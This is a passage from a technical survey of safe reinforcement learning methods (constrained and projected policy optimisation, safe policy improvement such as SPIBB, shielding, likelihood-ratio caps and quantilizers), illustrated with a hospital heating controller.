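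PCPO's advantage is in recovering from a violation. Suppose the current policy is two units north of the wall. No policy within one unit satisfies the limit, so CPO's problem has no solution, and CPO falls back on a step that only reduces cost. PCPO takes its reward step and then projects, which moves the policy 0.6 east and 2 south. By PCPO's estimate, the policy is within the limit after this one update. Reward falls, because moving south loses 8 and moving east gains only 1.8, but CPO's fallback step would not have moved the policy east. PCPO has also moved the policy more than twice as far as the trust region allows, and the bound on lost reward grows with the size of the violation.

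If the current policy satisfies the limit, the bound on lost reward is the same as CPO's, and a bound of the same form applies to excess cost. For long horizons such as γ = 0.99, both bounds are typically too loose to be useful, even at the δ of 0.0001 that Yang and colleagues used. The proof also assumes that the set of allowed policies is convex, which is not generally true when the policies are neural networks.

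In simulation, PCPO averaged 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 per cent more reward than the best existing methods. For the same reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO when steering a point around a circle, but about five times fewer in a traffic-merging task.

### SPACE: a baseline and a cost limit together

PCPO has no way to learn from an existing controller. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies*, add one in an algorithm called SPACE. The baseline policy may perform poorly and may itself break the cost limit. Each update has three steps:

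1. Take a TRPO step to increase the reward.
2. Project the result onto a region of radius h around the baseline. Distance here is J_D, the discounted sum of the KL divergences from the baseline in the states the policy visits.
3. Project that result onto the set of policies within the cost limit.

Solving these problems exactly is impractical for a neural network, so SPACE treats reward, distance and cost as linear in the network's parameters θ near the current policy. The whole update then becomes one formula:

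θ_new = θ + u F⁻¹g − [(u aᵀF⁻¹g + b) / (aᵀL⁻¹a)]₊ L⁻¹a − [(u cᵀF⁻¹g + e) / (cᵀL⁻¹c)]₊ L⁻¹c

The vectors g, a and c are the gradients of reward, distance from the baseline and cost. F is the Fisher information matrix from TRPO, and u = √(2δ/gᵀF⁻¹g) scales the step to the edge of the trust region. The current policy exceeds its distance limit by b = J_D − h and its cost limit by e = J_C − d. Each is negative when the policy is below that limit. The brackets [ ]₊ replace negative numbers with zero.

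The term u F⁻¹g is the reward step. The next term pulls the policy back towards the baseline. Its numerator is the predicted excess distance after the reward step, and its denominator is the reduction in distance per unit of correction. If the reward step stays within the radius, the bracket is zero and the baseline has no effect. The last term corrects any predicted excess cost in the same way. Setting L = F finds the nearest policy by KL divergence, while setting L to the identity matrix finds the nearest parameters by Euclidean distance.

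For example, suppose the baseline is one unit west of the current policy on the map, and KL divergence is half the squared distance, a good approximation for small changes. The current divergence is then 0.5. If h is 0.8, the reward step has a predicted divergence of 1.1, so the second step moves the policy 0.3 west. The third step moves it 0.3 south to the wall. The policy ends 0.3 east and 0.5 north of where it began.

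Its actual divergence from the baseline is 0.97, above the limit of 0.8. This is *linearisation error*, which arises because the straight-line estimate ignores the curvature of the distance. Here the error is half the squared length of the step, so a step a tenth as long would have a hundredth of the error.

The formula also ignores any change in cost from the pull towards the baseline, because it calculates the cost correction from the reward step alone. If the baseline breaks the cost limit, moving towards it will often raise the cost, and the update can end above the limit even when the linear estimates are exact.

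### Why the radius has to grow

Suppose the baseline controller leaves wards cold 6 per cent of the time, the limit is 2 per cent, and every policy within radius h of the baseline leaves them cold at least 4 per cent of the time. No policy can then meet the limit and stay within the radius. With a fixed radius, the second step would keep moving the policy towards the baseline and the third would keep moving it away. A fixed radius can also keep a learner from improving on a baseline that is safe but wasteful, because the better policies may all lie outside the region.

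SPACE therefore starts with a small radius and enlarges it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous update:

h_new = h + v (J_C − d)²

Yang and colleagues set v to 10. They prove that a large enough increase extends the region around the baseline to the boundary of the cost limit, so some policy satisfies both conditions. The region need not contain the best policy.

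This rule gives much weaker protection than a fixed distance limit, because the radius never shrinks and can grow very quickly. In the point-circle task, the cost limit and the initial radius were both 5, and a single triggering update with a cost of 7 would add 40 to the radius. Estimates of cost and reward are noisy, so some increases will happen by chance. Because the rule squares the gap between the cost and its limit, the radius also grows when the reward falls while the cost is well below the limit. SPACE therefore uses the baseline as an early guide but doesn't ensure that the policy stays near it.

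### How well SPACE worked

Yang and colleagues tested SPACE on five kinds of task, with five runs of each.

| Task | Reward for | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collecting green apples | Few red apples |
| Circle | Moving fast around a wide circle | Little time outside a narrower safe area |
| Traffic lights | Keeping traffic moving | No light red for more than 7 seconds |
| Traffic merge | Getting vehicles through | No human driver slow for more than 10 seconds |
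| Car racing | Covering the track | At most 5 uses of the brake |

The racing baseline came from 20 minutes of play by a person who did not know about the braking limit. It earned a reward of only about 5, but SPACE learned to drive much better.

The experiments compared SPACE with PCPO, which ignored the baseline, and with versions of CPO and PCPO that penalised distance from it. Two of these versions used a fixed penalty weight, and two were meant to reduce it over time, like the fading cloning terms described earlier. On average, SPACE had 10 times fewer violations and 40 per cent more reward than the other methods. It was the only method to satisfy the limits on the traffic and racing tasks. On the traffic-light task it finished with less reward than the others, but they had not found policies within the limit.

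SPACE's advantage over fading penalties is less clear than those averages imply. On the gather and circle tasks, the fading versions did about as well as SPACE or slightly better. SPACE's lead came from the harder tasks, such as car racing, where the CPO version failed to improve the reward. All the penalties also started with a weight of 1 in every task. The published fading rule raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1 at each update, which would leave a weight of 1 unchanged, so these may not have been fair tests of a fading penalty.

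Enlarging the radius increased reward on only some tasks. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with a growing radius as with a fixed one. When a point had to gather apples, the two versions earned the same. The starting radius had little effect on average results, but in car racing the reward varied six times as much between runs with a starting radius of 1 as with 25. Yang and colleagues suspect that when the policy starts far outside a small region, the linear projection becomes inaccurate and makes the policy zigzag.

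The extra projection added little computing time. An update on the point-circle task took 51 seconds with SPACE and 35 with PCPO, but SPACE was faster on several larger tasks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SPACE still breaks the limit while it learns. This is a more serious problem, because a hospital could not accept such violations on real wards.

### Starting safe and checking every update

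Linearisation error matters less if the learner measures the safety of each proposed policy before adopting it. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) do this in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*. Their method, SCPO, adds the output of a neural network to a safe controller. This output is zero at first, so the combined policy starts out safe. The learner then projects each change in the network's weights onto a set that it estimates to be safe.

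SCPO builds this set from recent trial updates and their measured safety scores, without needing the gradient of those scores. It also accounts for curvature. Suppose a safety score is 0.2 below its limit and rises by 1 per unit of movement. A linear estimate would allow a move of 0.2. If curvature could raise the score by as much as the square of the distance moved, SCPO would allow only 0.17. It then tests the new policy, and if the policy fails, it increases the assumed curvature and tries again.

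As long as the current policy is safe, the allowed set is never empty, because it includes making no change. Every later policy therefore passes the same tests as the first. That guarantee covers only the chosen test scenarios, and it requires somewhere harmless to run them, such as an accurate simulator.

Cao and colleagues trained a network to fit a wavy curve while keeping its output between −1.4 and 1.4, although parts of the curve lay outside that range. With SCPO, the output followed the curve up to the limit and stayed there, whereas a soft penalty allowed violations. They say the comparison is not fully fair because the penalty could use gradients of the constraint, which SCPO did not use, but this difference favoured the penalty. They also trained a controller for a simple moving object to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The learned controller moved towards the expert's behaviour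 but could still bring the object to rest from the states where the safe controller could. Both problems are very small, and the method is conservative because it can only combine directions from recent updates.

SCPO limits safety scores and the size of each update, so a policy can stay within both limits at every update and still end up far from the safe controller.

### Projecting actions in a heating controller

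Projection can also apply to each action instead of to the policy. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated heating and ventilation in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* Their learners used PPO to set the airflow and heating in each zone of a building every five minutes. The overall loss weighted discomfort at 0.6, and energy costs and carbon emissions at 0.2 each.

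One learner trained directly on this loss, with its fixed penalty for discomfort. Another used a Lagrangian penalty, whose weight rose while discomfort exceeded a threshold. A third used a model of the building to predict which actions would keep each zone within its comfort range, and replaced any action outside that set with the nearest action in it.

The table gives the total loss per step in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets. Lower is better.

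| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

At the first evaluation, projection caused about 1/150 as much discomfort as either penalty, which is what a hospital would want from a learner on live wards. With longer training, the Lagrangian learner overtook the projected learner, which began to waste energy and emit more carbon. The last two rows average only two runs per method, but the projected learner got worse in both.

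Chen and colleagues did not establish the cause. The learner may have credited the wrong action. If the policy chooses to shut off a radiator and the projection changes this to half heat, the building responds to half heat, but PPO treats the result as evidence about shutting the radiator off.

This projection enforces a service requirement but does not limit how far the policy can move from any existing controller. It keeps the temperature predicted by the building model in range, so the actual temperature can still leave the range if the model is wrong. When no action can bring a zone into range within five minutes, as can happen when a cold building warms up, the allowed set is empty and the policy's own action goes through unchanged.

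With a model that good, learning a policy may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues also built a planner that used the model to choose the cheapest action within the comfort limit. On the competition's hidden test buildings, its loss was 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the Lagrangian learner, 0.050 for projection and 0.059 for the fixed penalty. In the planner, a penalty worked as well as the hard limit if its weight was large enough. But the weight that did best on the training buildings did 3.9 per cent worse than the hard limit on 48 new buildings, because the cost of keeping people comfortable varied between buildings.

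### Projections inside the network

If misplaced credit is the problem, the learner can include the projection in its gradient calculation. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for trust regions. Their policies choose actions from a bell curve, and a final network layer moves any curve that is too far from the previous policy's back to the edge of the trust region. The projected mean is

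(new mean + ω × old mean) / (1 + ω), where ω = √(squared distance / limit) − 1

Distance is measured in standard deviations of the old policy. Suppose the old policy sets a heating valve to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the network outputs a mean of 0.3. That is three standard deviations away, so the squared distance is 9. With a limit of 1, ω is 2 and the projected mean is 0.1. A similar formula gives the projected spread.

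The layer applies the limit separately in every state the learner samples, whereas TRPO limits only the average. The limit doesn't cover states outside the sample. In experiments, the layers matched or beat existing methods and depended much less on implementation details.

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models, where the "action" is the next token. At each token position, TROLL compares the new model's probabilities with those of the old model, which wrote the training answers. If KL(new‖old) exceeds the limit, TROLL takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the two models' probabilities, with just enough weight on the old model to meet the limit. For example, if the old model shuts off the boiler 1 per cent of the time and the new one 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.14 nats. A limit of 0.05 would reduce shut-offs to 5.5 per cent.

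PPO's clipping crudely approximates such a limit. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as estimating the total variation between two policies from a single sampled token. TROLL's projection also preserves gradient information that clipping discards.

Projecting all 151,936 tokens in a typical vocabulary at every position would take far too much computation. TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens, since 5 to 10 of them usually hold more than 99.99 per cent of the probability, and projects only where the update exceeds the limit. Replacing clipping with TROLL raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. Some models that failed to train at all with clipping trained stably with TROLL.

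The projection applies only during training, so users get the network's unprojected output. Becker and colleagues, like Otto and colleagues, add a penalty that pulls this output towards the projected version, but a penalty cannot guarantee that the output stays within the limit. This matters because a language model's answer depends on every token in it. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that guarantees of improvement depend on the largest divergence at any token, and proposes excluding a whole answer from training if any token exceeds the limit. TROLL measures distance from the previous version of the model, so, like other trust regions, it does not limit the total change.

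## Changing the baseline only where the data is sufficient

A KL limit of 0.05 nats permits the same changes whether the hospital has logged a hundred mornings or a million. But a million mornings would include about 10,000 boiler shut-offs, enough to estimate the effect of a shut-off quite precisely. *Safe policy improvement* methods therefore make the allowed changes depend on the amount of data. In the usual setting, one known policy μ is both the baseline and the behaviour policy, and the learner departs from it only where the logs contain enough data to support the change.

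### The guarantee

The learner receives the logs and the baseline, and has to return a policy π that satisfies

Pr[J(π) ≥ J(μ) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

The margin ζ is the largest acceptable loss, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it. If the baseline's return is 0.4, ζ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the new policy must have a return of at least 0.3 with at least 95 per cent probability.

A learner that always returns the baseline satisfies this condition, so a method is useful only if it also finds improvements. The guarantee concerns average return, so a policy can satisfy it and still have very low returns in some episodes.

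### Two earlier approaches

*High-confidence policy improvement* (e.g. Thomas et al., 2015) tests a finished policy on logged data. It multiplies each recorded return by the likelihood ratios of all the actions in that run, which gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. It then calculates a lower confidence bound on that estimate and keeps the baseline unless the bound is high enough.

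The weakness of this approach is its high variance. Suppose the baseline chooses between two heating actions with equal probability every hour and the new policy always chooses the same one. Only one logged day in 17 million would match the new policy for all 24 hours, and that day's return would get a weight of 17 million. Almost every realistic log would therefore give an estimate of zero. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, also object that the tests by Thomas and colleagues assume normally distributed estimates, which is wrong when there are few runs. However, the approach needs no model of the environment, so its guarantees can extend to problems with infinitely many states.

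*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) criticises tests that either accept or reject a whole policy. The logs may contain enough data to support a change in one state but not in another, in which case the learner should change the policy only in the first. A test can also reject a policy that is certainly better. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy earns 11 if an unknown feature of the environment is favourable and −9 if it is not, while the baseline earns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but a test that compares its worst case (−9) with the baseline's best case (10) rejects it.

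Their alternative evaluates both policies under the same assumptions. The learner considers every model of the environment that is consistent with the logs, and looks for the policy π that maximises

the minimum over plausible models M of [J_M(π) − J_M(μ)]

This is *robust baseline regret* with the sign reversed. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is among the plausible models, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

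The solution may have to choose actions at random. Suppose there are two plausible models and two possible changes to the baseline. The first change gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second, and the second change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but a policy that chooses between them with equal probability gains 0.5 on average under both models.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so they approximate it by assuming that the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. In a simulation of buying and selling electricity with a battery, the approximation did best in most cases, though they averaged only five runs. The assumption is reasonable if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state, because the logs then contain many examples of that action. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019),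 in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that if the baseline takes every action some of the time, the approximation treats the whole estimated model as exact and gives no protection.

### SPIBB: copy the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, replaces the search over plausible models with a simple rule about counts. It works as follows:

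1. Count how often each action appears in each state, and estimate rewards and next-state probabilities from the logs.
2. Mark every state-action pair that appears no more than N times.
3. Calculate the value of each action in the estimated model, starting with the baseline policy.
4. In each state, give every marked action exactly its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest value.
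5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

In the earlier mild-morning example, turning the heating down earns 1 and shutting off the boiler earns −1, though the critic estimates 3 for the shut-off. If only the shut-off has too few records, SPIBB keeps it at its baseline probability of 0.01 and gives the other 0.99 to turning the heating down. The new policy earns 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, compared with 0.28 for the baseline and about 0.37 for the best KL penalty.

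The false estimate of 3 has no effect here, and a larger error wouldn't either. The new policy is 1.2 nats from the baseline, which a tight KL limit would forbid, but it only moves probability between two well-understood actions. SPIBB thus avoids a weakness of the support constraints described earlier, which allow any action above some *probability* in the data even if there are too few records to estimate its value.

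SPIBB can change the baseline policy in a state only if at least two actions there are well observed. If only one is, the probability left for that action is what the baseline already gave it.

A relaxed variant can lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it, so the learner can drop an action that looks bad after only a few records. Laroche and colleagues could not extend the safety guarantee to this variant. If a few unlucky records made the frost-protection override look harmful, the relaxed variant could remove it, whereas ordinary SPIBB would keep its probability at 1 per cent. In most of their experiments, however, the relaxed variant performed better and was safer.

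### How many records are enough?

SPIBB satisfies the guarantee with the margin

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible absolute return, and Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The first part of the formula allows for estimation error, and the second part is the improvement the model predicts, which offsets some of that error.

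The square root comes from a standard inequality. After N records of a state-action pair, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true next-state distributions exceeds e with probability at most 2^|S| exp(−Ne²/2). The factor 2^|S| is the number of sets of next states on which the estimate could be wrong. Setting this bound to δ/(|S||A|) keeps the total risk over all pairs at most δ, and solving for e gives the square root, apart from a factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

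Consider a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum return of 1 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is 25.6. For the estimation term alone to be 0.1, N has to be

32 × 25.6 / (0.1² × 0.05²) ≈ 33 million

That is 33 million records of *each* pair that SPIBB may change. Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20. At N = 20, the estimation term is 128, although no return can exceed 1. The bound on e is 1.6, close to the maximum difference of 2 between any two distributions, so 20 records guarantee almost nothing about where an action leads.

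The theorem therefore explains why copying the baseline helps, but only experiments can provide evidence for the thresholds people use.

### Testing for rare disasters

Average performance across datasets is a poor test of safety. Suppose 99 datasets out of 100 lead to a policy with a return of 0.55 and the other to one with a return of 0. The average is 0.54, well above a baseline of 0.4, but a hospital has only one dataset and might have the bad one.

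To measure the risk of learning a bad policy from an unlucky dataset, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each experiment on small problems, trained a policy on each and reported the mean score of the worst 1 per cent of policies. Each policy's score is already an average, so this measure does not capture the occasional poor runs of a policy that performs well on average.

The main test was a grid of 25 squares in which a player had to reach the opposite corner. Each move went in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6.

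Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1 per cent of results were far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. If an action's single record ended well, the model predicted that it always would, and the learned policy strongly favoured that action. The relaxed form of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent. Ordinary SPIBB did too, except with low thresholds on datasets of ten runs.

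A rival method, which subtracts κ/√N from the reward of an action with N records, matched SPIBB on average but not in its worst runs. It was also very sensitive to κ. It worked well at 0.003 but behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning at 0.002, and at 0.004 the agent stayed in the well-explored centre of the grid instead of heading for the goal. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe, but the version that performed best had δ = 0.9, which nominally allows a 90 per cent chance of failure.

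When a random policy gathered the data instead of the baseline, SPIBB still did better than the other methods, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and there were no more than 20 recorded runs.

Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1 per cent. When the baseline was only slightly better than random, SPIBB was too cautious, and ordinary reinforcement learning and the reward-adjustment method did better on average. They were also safe, because almost any sensible policy beat such a baseline. SPIBB caught up as the datasets grew. It therefore helps most when the baseline is already good, as in a hospital whose controller works well.

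The last test used a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. Because no state repeats exactly, the learner needs *pseudo-counts*. A record of the same action at distance d from the current state counts as 1 − d of a visit, or as nothing if d exceeds 1. Laroche and colleagues combined pseudo-counts with deep Q-learning (DQN) and trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps.

Over 300 runs per setting, plain DQN did significantly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 per cent averaged the lowest possible score. SPIBB improved average performance at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst 10 per cent from a threshold of 8. The safety theorem applies only to finite problems with true counts. Pseudo-counts depend on a sensible measure of distance, because two rooms at the same temperature might not be interchangeable if one has an open window.

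### Smaller changes for uncertain actions

SPIBB treats an action with one record too few very differently from an action just over the threshold. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cut-off with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires in every state that

Σ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Changing the probability of a rarely seen action uses up the budget quickly, while changing that of a common one costs little.

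Suppose the hospital has logged 1,000 mornings. It left the heating as it was on 700, turned it down on 290 and shut off the boiler on 10. The table treats this as the only state, uses the critic's estimates of 0, 1 and 3, and applies one of Nadjahi and colleagues' error bounds with δ set to 0.05.

| Method | Keep | Turn down | Shut off | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.28 |
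| SPIBB, threshold 20 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| SPIBB, threshold 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.625 | 0.010 | 0.61 |
| Soft-SPIBB, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

Moving probability to the shut-off uses 3.7 times as much of the budget as moving the same amount to turning the heating down. With the small budget, the learner moves probability only to turning the heating down, until the budget runs out, because that gives more estimated reward per unit of budget. With the large budget, it has enough left to move probability to the shut-off too, and ends up slightly worse than the baseline. SPIBB does better than the learner with either budget if its threshold is right, but much worse if the threshold is too low, because it then puts all the movable probability on a single misjudged action.

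Nadjahi and colleagues offered a proof that Soft-SPIBB is safe, and later papers repeated the claim. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof rests on an assumption that often fails. The assumption is that the learner's average uncertainty about the next state and action is less than 1/γ times its uncertainty about the current ones.

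In their simple counterexample, an action leads to one of n end states with equal probability. If the logs contain the action N times, they contain each end state about N/n times, so the error bound at each end state is about √n times larger. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows the bound to increase by at most 5 per cent, but with only two end states it increases by 41 per cent. Scholl and colleagues also searched random environments like those in the earlier tests. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

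Their repair adds a condition. In every state, the new policy's actions must be at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to estimates of the *baseline's* action values. The learner has to get these estimates by averaging independent recorded returns, because the proof does not work for values calculated from a model. The new policy's return is then lower than the baseline's by at most

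ε G_max/(1 − γ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max is the largest possible size of a return in any single run.

For a margin of 0.1 in the 25-state problem, ε must be 0.005. Switching completely from one action to another would then take about 2.7 million records of each action. That is a twelfth of SPIBB's requirement, but still far too many for a building that makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year. In their performance tests on random environments, Scholl and colleagues set ε to 2 and δ to 1. With δ at 1, the theorem holds with a probability of at least zero, so it guarantees nothing.

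Another version limits only *increases* in probability, as the relaxed variant of SPIBB does. It has no proof of safety, but in tests it performed best of the SPIBB family.

### When the baseline is unknown

If the hospital's logs come from a caretaker, the probability of each action is unknown. Simão and colleagues estimate it from the share of a state's records in which the caretaker took that action. For states missing from the logs, they assume all actions are equally likely. In their experiments, this performed only slightly worse than using the true baseline.

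The guarantee becomes weaker, because the estimated baseline may itself be worse than the real one. The margin grows by

[2R_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′))/(2n)]

where R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of recorded *runs* and the probability of failure rises by 2δ′. With 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum reward of 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping this extra margin to 0.1 takes about 25 million runs.

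An estimated baseline is especially likely to miss rare safety actions. If the caretaker triggers the frost-protection override on 1 per cent of visits to some state and the logs contain 20 such visits, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them includes the override. The estimated baseline then gives the override a probability of zero in that state, and SPIBB copies that zero into the new policy.

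### Getting more from the same records

The data requirements are huge partly because the bound allows every action to lead to every state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this in the proof by treating an outcome with many possibilities as an equivalent series of yes-or-no questions, first whether the building ended up in state 1, then, if not, whether it ended up in state 2, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so the term 2^|S| disappears from the bound. The number of questions increases the data requirement only logarithmically.

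The table gives the records needed per state-action pair for a margin of 0.1, with 4 actions and the other settings as before.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Yes-or-no bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 million | 18 million |
| 100 | 101 million | 22 million |
| 1,000 | 903 million | 28 million |

The algorithm does not change. Wienhöft and colleagues also derived a somewhat tighter bound, but acknowledge that all these numbers are still infeasible in practice. For their experiments, they calculated the margin implied by an ordinary SPIBB threshold, then used their bounds to find the lower threshold with the same margin. On the grid task, the tighter bound let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with about half as much data.

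Knowledge of how the environment works can reduce the data needed much further. On an icy grid, for example, the player may have the same unknown chance of slipping on every square, so a slip on any square is evidence about all of them. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) combines the counts of all state-action pairs with the same unknown probabilities. If 25 squares have 8 records each, the combined count is 200, so all 25 meet a threshold of 200. The hospital could likewise pool records from identical radiators on different floors, provided they really do behave identically.

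Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome, no good policy will use it. In tests with 1,024 random seeds, combining counts reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing actions saved about as much data on two other tasks but made no difference on the remaining three. A more exact way to find removable actions was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single state-action pair.

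Combining counts makes an unlucky sample more damaging, because one wrong estimate affects many states. On three tasks the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with combined counts than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses were within the margin ζ, but this is weak reassurance because, at a threshold of 200 and a discount factor of 0.95, the margin is more than ten times the largest possible loss. It is more reassuring that raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced the losses and kept the savings in data.

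### When the baseline is itself unsafe

SPIBB copies the baseline, including its dangerous actions, wherever records are few. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore adds a *shield*, which forbids actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. To build the shield, someone has to specify which states are unsafe, which are goals and which transitions are possible.

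The learner uses the logs to put an interval around every transition probability. For each action, it calculates the chance of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within those intervals and the safest choices afterwards. If the risk of failure exceeds a limit, the shield forbids the action. The baseline's probability for forbidden actions is shared equally among the allowed ones, and SPIBB then improves this corrected baseline.

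Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four tasks. Shielding helped most with small datasets and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. In a simplified Pacman game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen-lake task, shielded learners almost never produced a policy with a negative score, which would mean falling into a hole, but with little data they often learned to avoid the holes without ever reaching the goal. Given enough data, shielded and unshielded learners performed about equally well on most tasks.

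The statistical guarantee contributes little to these gains on small datasets. In the random environments, the interval for a transition with three records covers every probability from 0 to 1, and with 100 records the estimate is still uncertain by about 0.22 either way. If no action in a state meets the risk limit, the method allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer holds. Much of the early benefit probably comes from knowing which states are dangerous and which transitions are possible.

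The shield also checks each action separately, without counting the risks already taken. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and a shortcut across the ice carries a 5 per cent chance of falling in. The shield allows the shortcut every time, if a safe route exists afterwards. A policy that takes 20 such shortcuts has a 64 per cent chance of falling in, even though each action is within the limit.

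## Capping likelihood ratios and falling back on the baseline during live use

Suppose a hospital knows that its wards get dangerously cold on 0.1 per cent of days under its current heating controller, but not which of the controller's actions cause this. If no possible sequence of events in a day is more than ten times as likely under a new controller as under the current one, the wards will get dangerously cold on at most 1 per cent of days under the new controller.

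The proof takes one line. Let τ be everything that happens in an episode, here one day's states and actions, and let C be the cap on the likelihood ratio. Then

Pr(harm under π) = Σ Pr(τ under π) ≤ C × Σ Pr(τ under μ) = C × Pr(harm under μ)

where both sums run over the harmful episodes. The same argument covers average cost, provided that costs are never negative. It needs no critic, and no count of records for each action like SPIBB's.

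A KL limit protects much less against rare harms than a cap on the likelihood ratio does. A cap of ten keeps KL(π‖μ) below ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would let a harm that occurs on 0.1 per cent of days under the baseline occur on 43 per cent of days.

The cap also protects precautions that the baseline rarely omits. If the current controller triggers the frost-protection override in 999 of every 1,000 frosts, a cap of ten lets the new controller omit it at most ten times as often, so it still triggers the override at least 99 per cent of the time. The cap doesn't help with common harms. If the wards are too cold on 10 per cent of days under the current controller, a cap of ten allows them to be too cold every day.

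### Caps on single steps multiply

The cap has to hold for the likelihood ratio of a whole episode. Both controllers face the same weather and the same building, so the probabilities of the weather and of the building's response cancel, and the ratio for a day is the product of the ratios for its 24 hourly actions. Because the ratios multiply, an hourly cap that looks strict can allow a very large ratio over a week.

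| Cap on each hourly action | Resulting cap for a day | Resulting cap for a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.27 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | 9.8 | 9 million |
| 1.2 | 79 | 20 trillion |

The last row uses the top of PPO's usual clip range, although PPO measures its ratios from the previous policy.

These are upper limits, and a policy that changes only a few actions will stay well below them. But the probability of some harms can grow this fast. Suppose a pipe freezes only if the boiler is off for three hours in a row, and the baseline shuts it off 1 per cent of the time, independently each hour. Raising that to 10 per cent stays within a cap of ten on every action, yet makes the boiler a thousand times as likely to be off for any given three hours in a row.

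A controller can enforce a cap of ten for the whole day by keeping a running product of its ratios. It chooses each action so that the product cannot exceed ten, and follows the baseline once the product reaches ten. The ratio is then 1 at every remaining step, so the product stays at ten.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor based the *quantilizer* (2016) on this argument while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, illustrates the problem with the example of a program built to make money on the stock market whether or not it causes a crash.

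A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated reward and samples from the baseline policy, restricted to the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of its probability. Each of these actions becomes 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, and the rest are never chosen. At q = 0.1, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times the baseline's. No other policy that caps this likelihood ratio at 1/q has a higher estimated reward.

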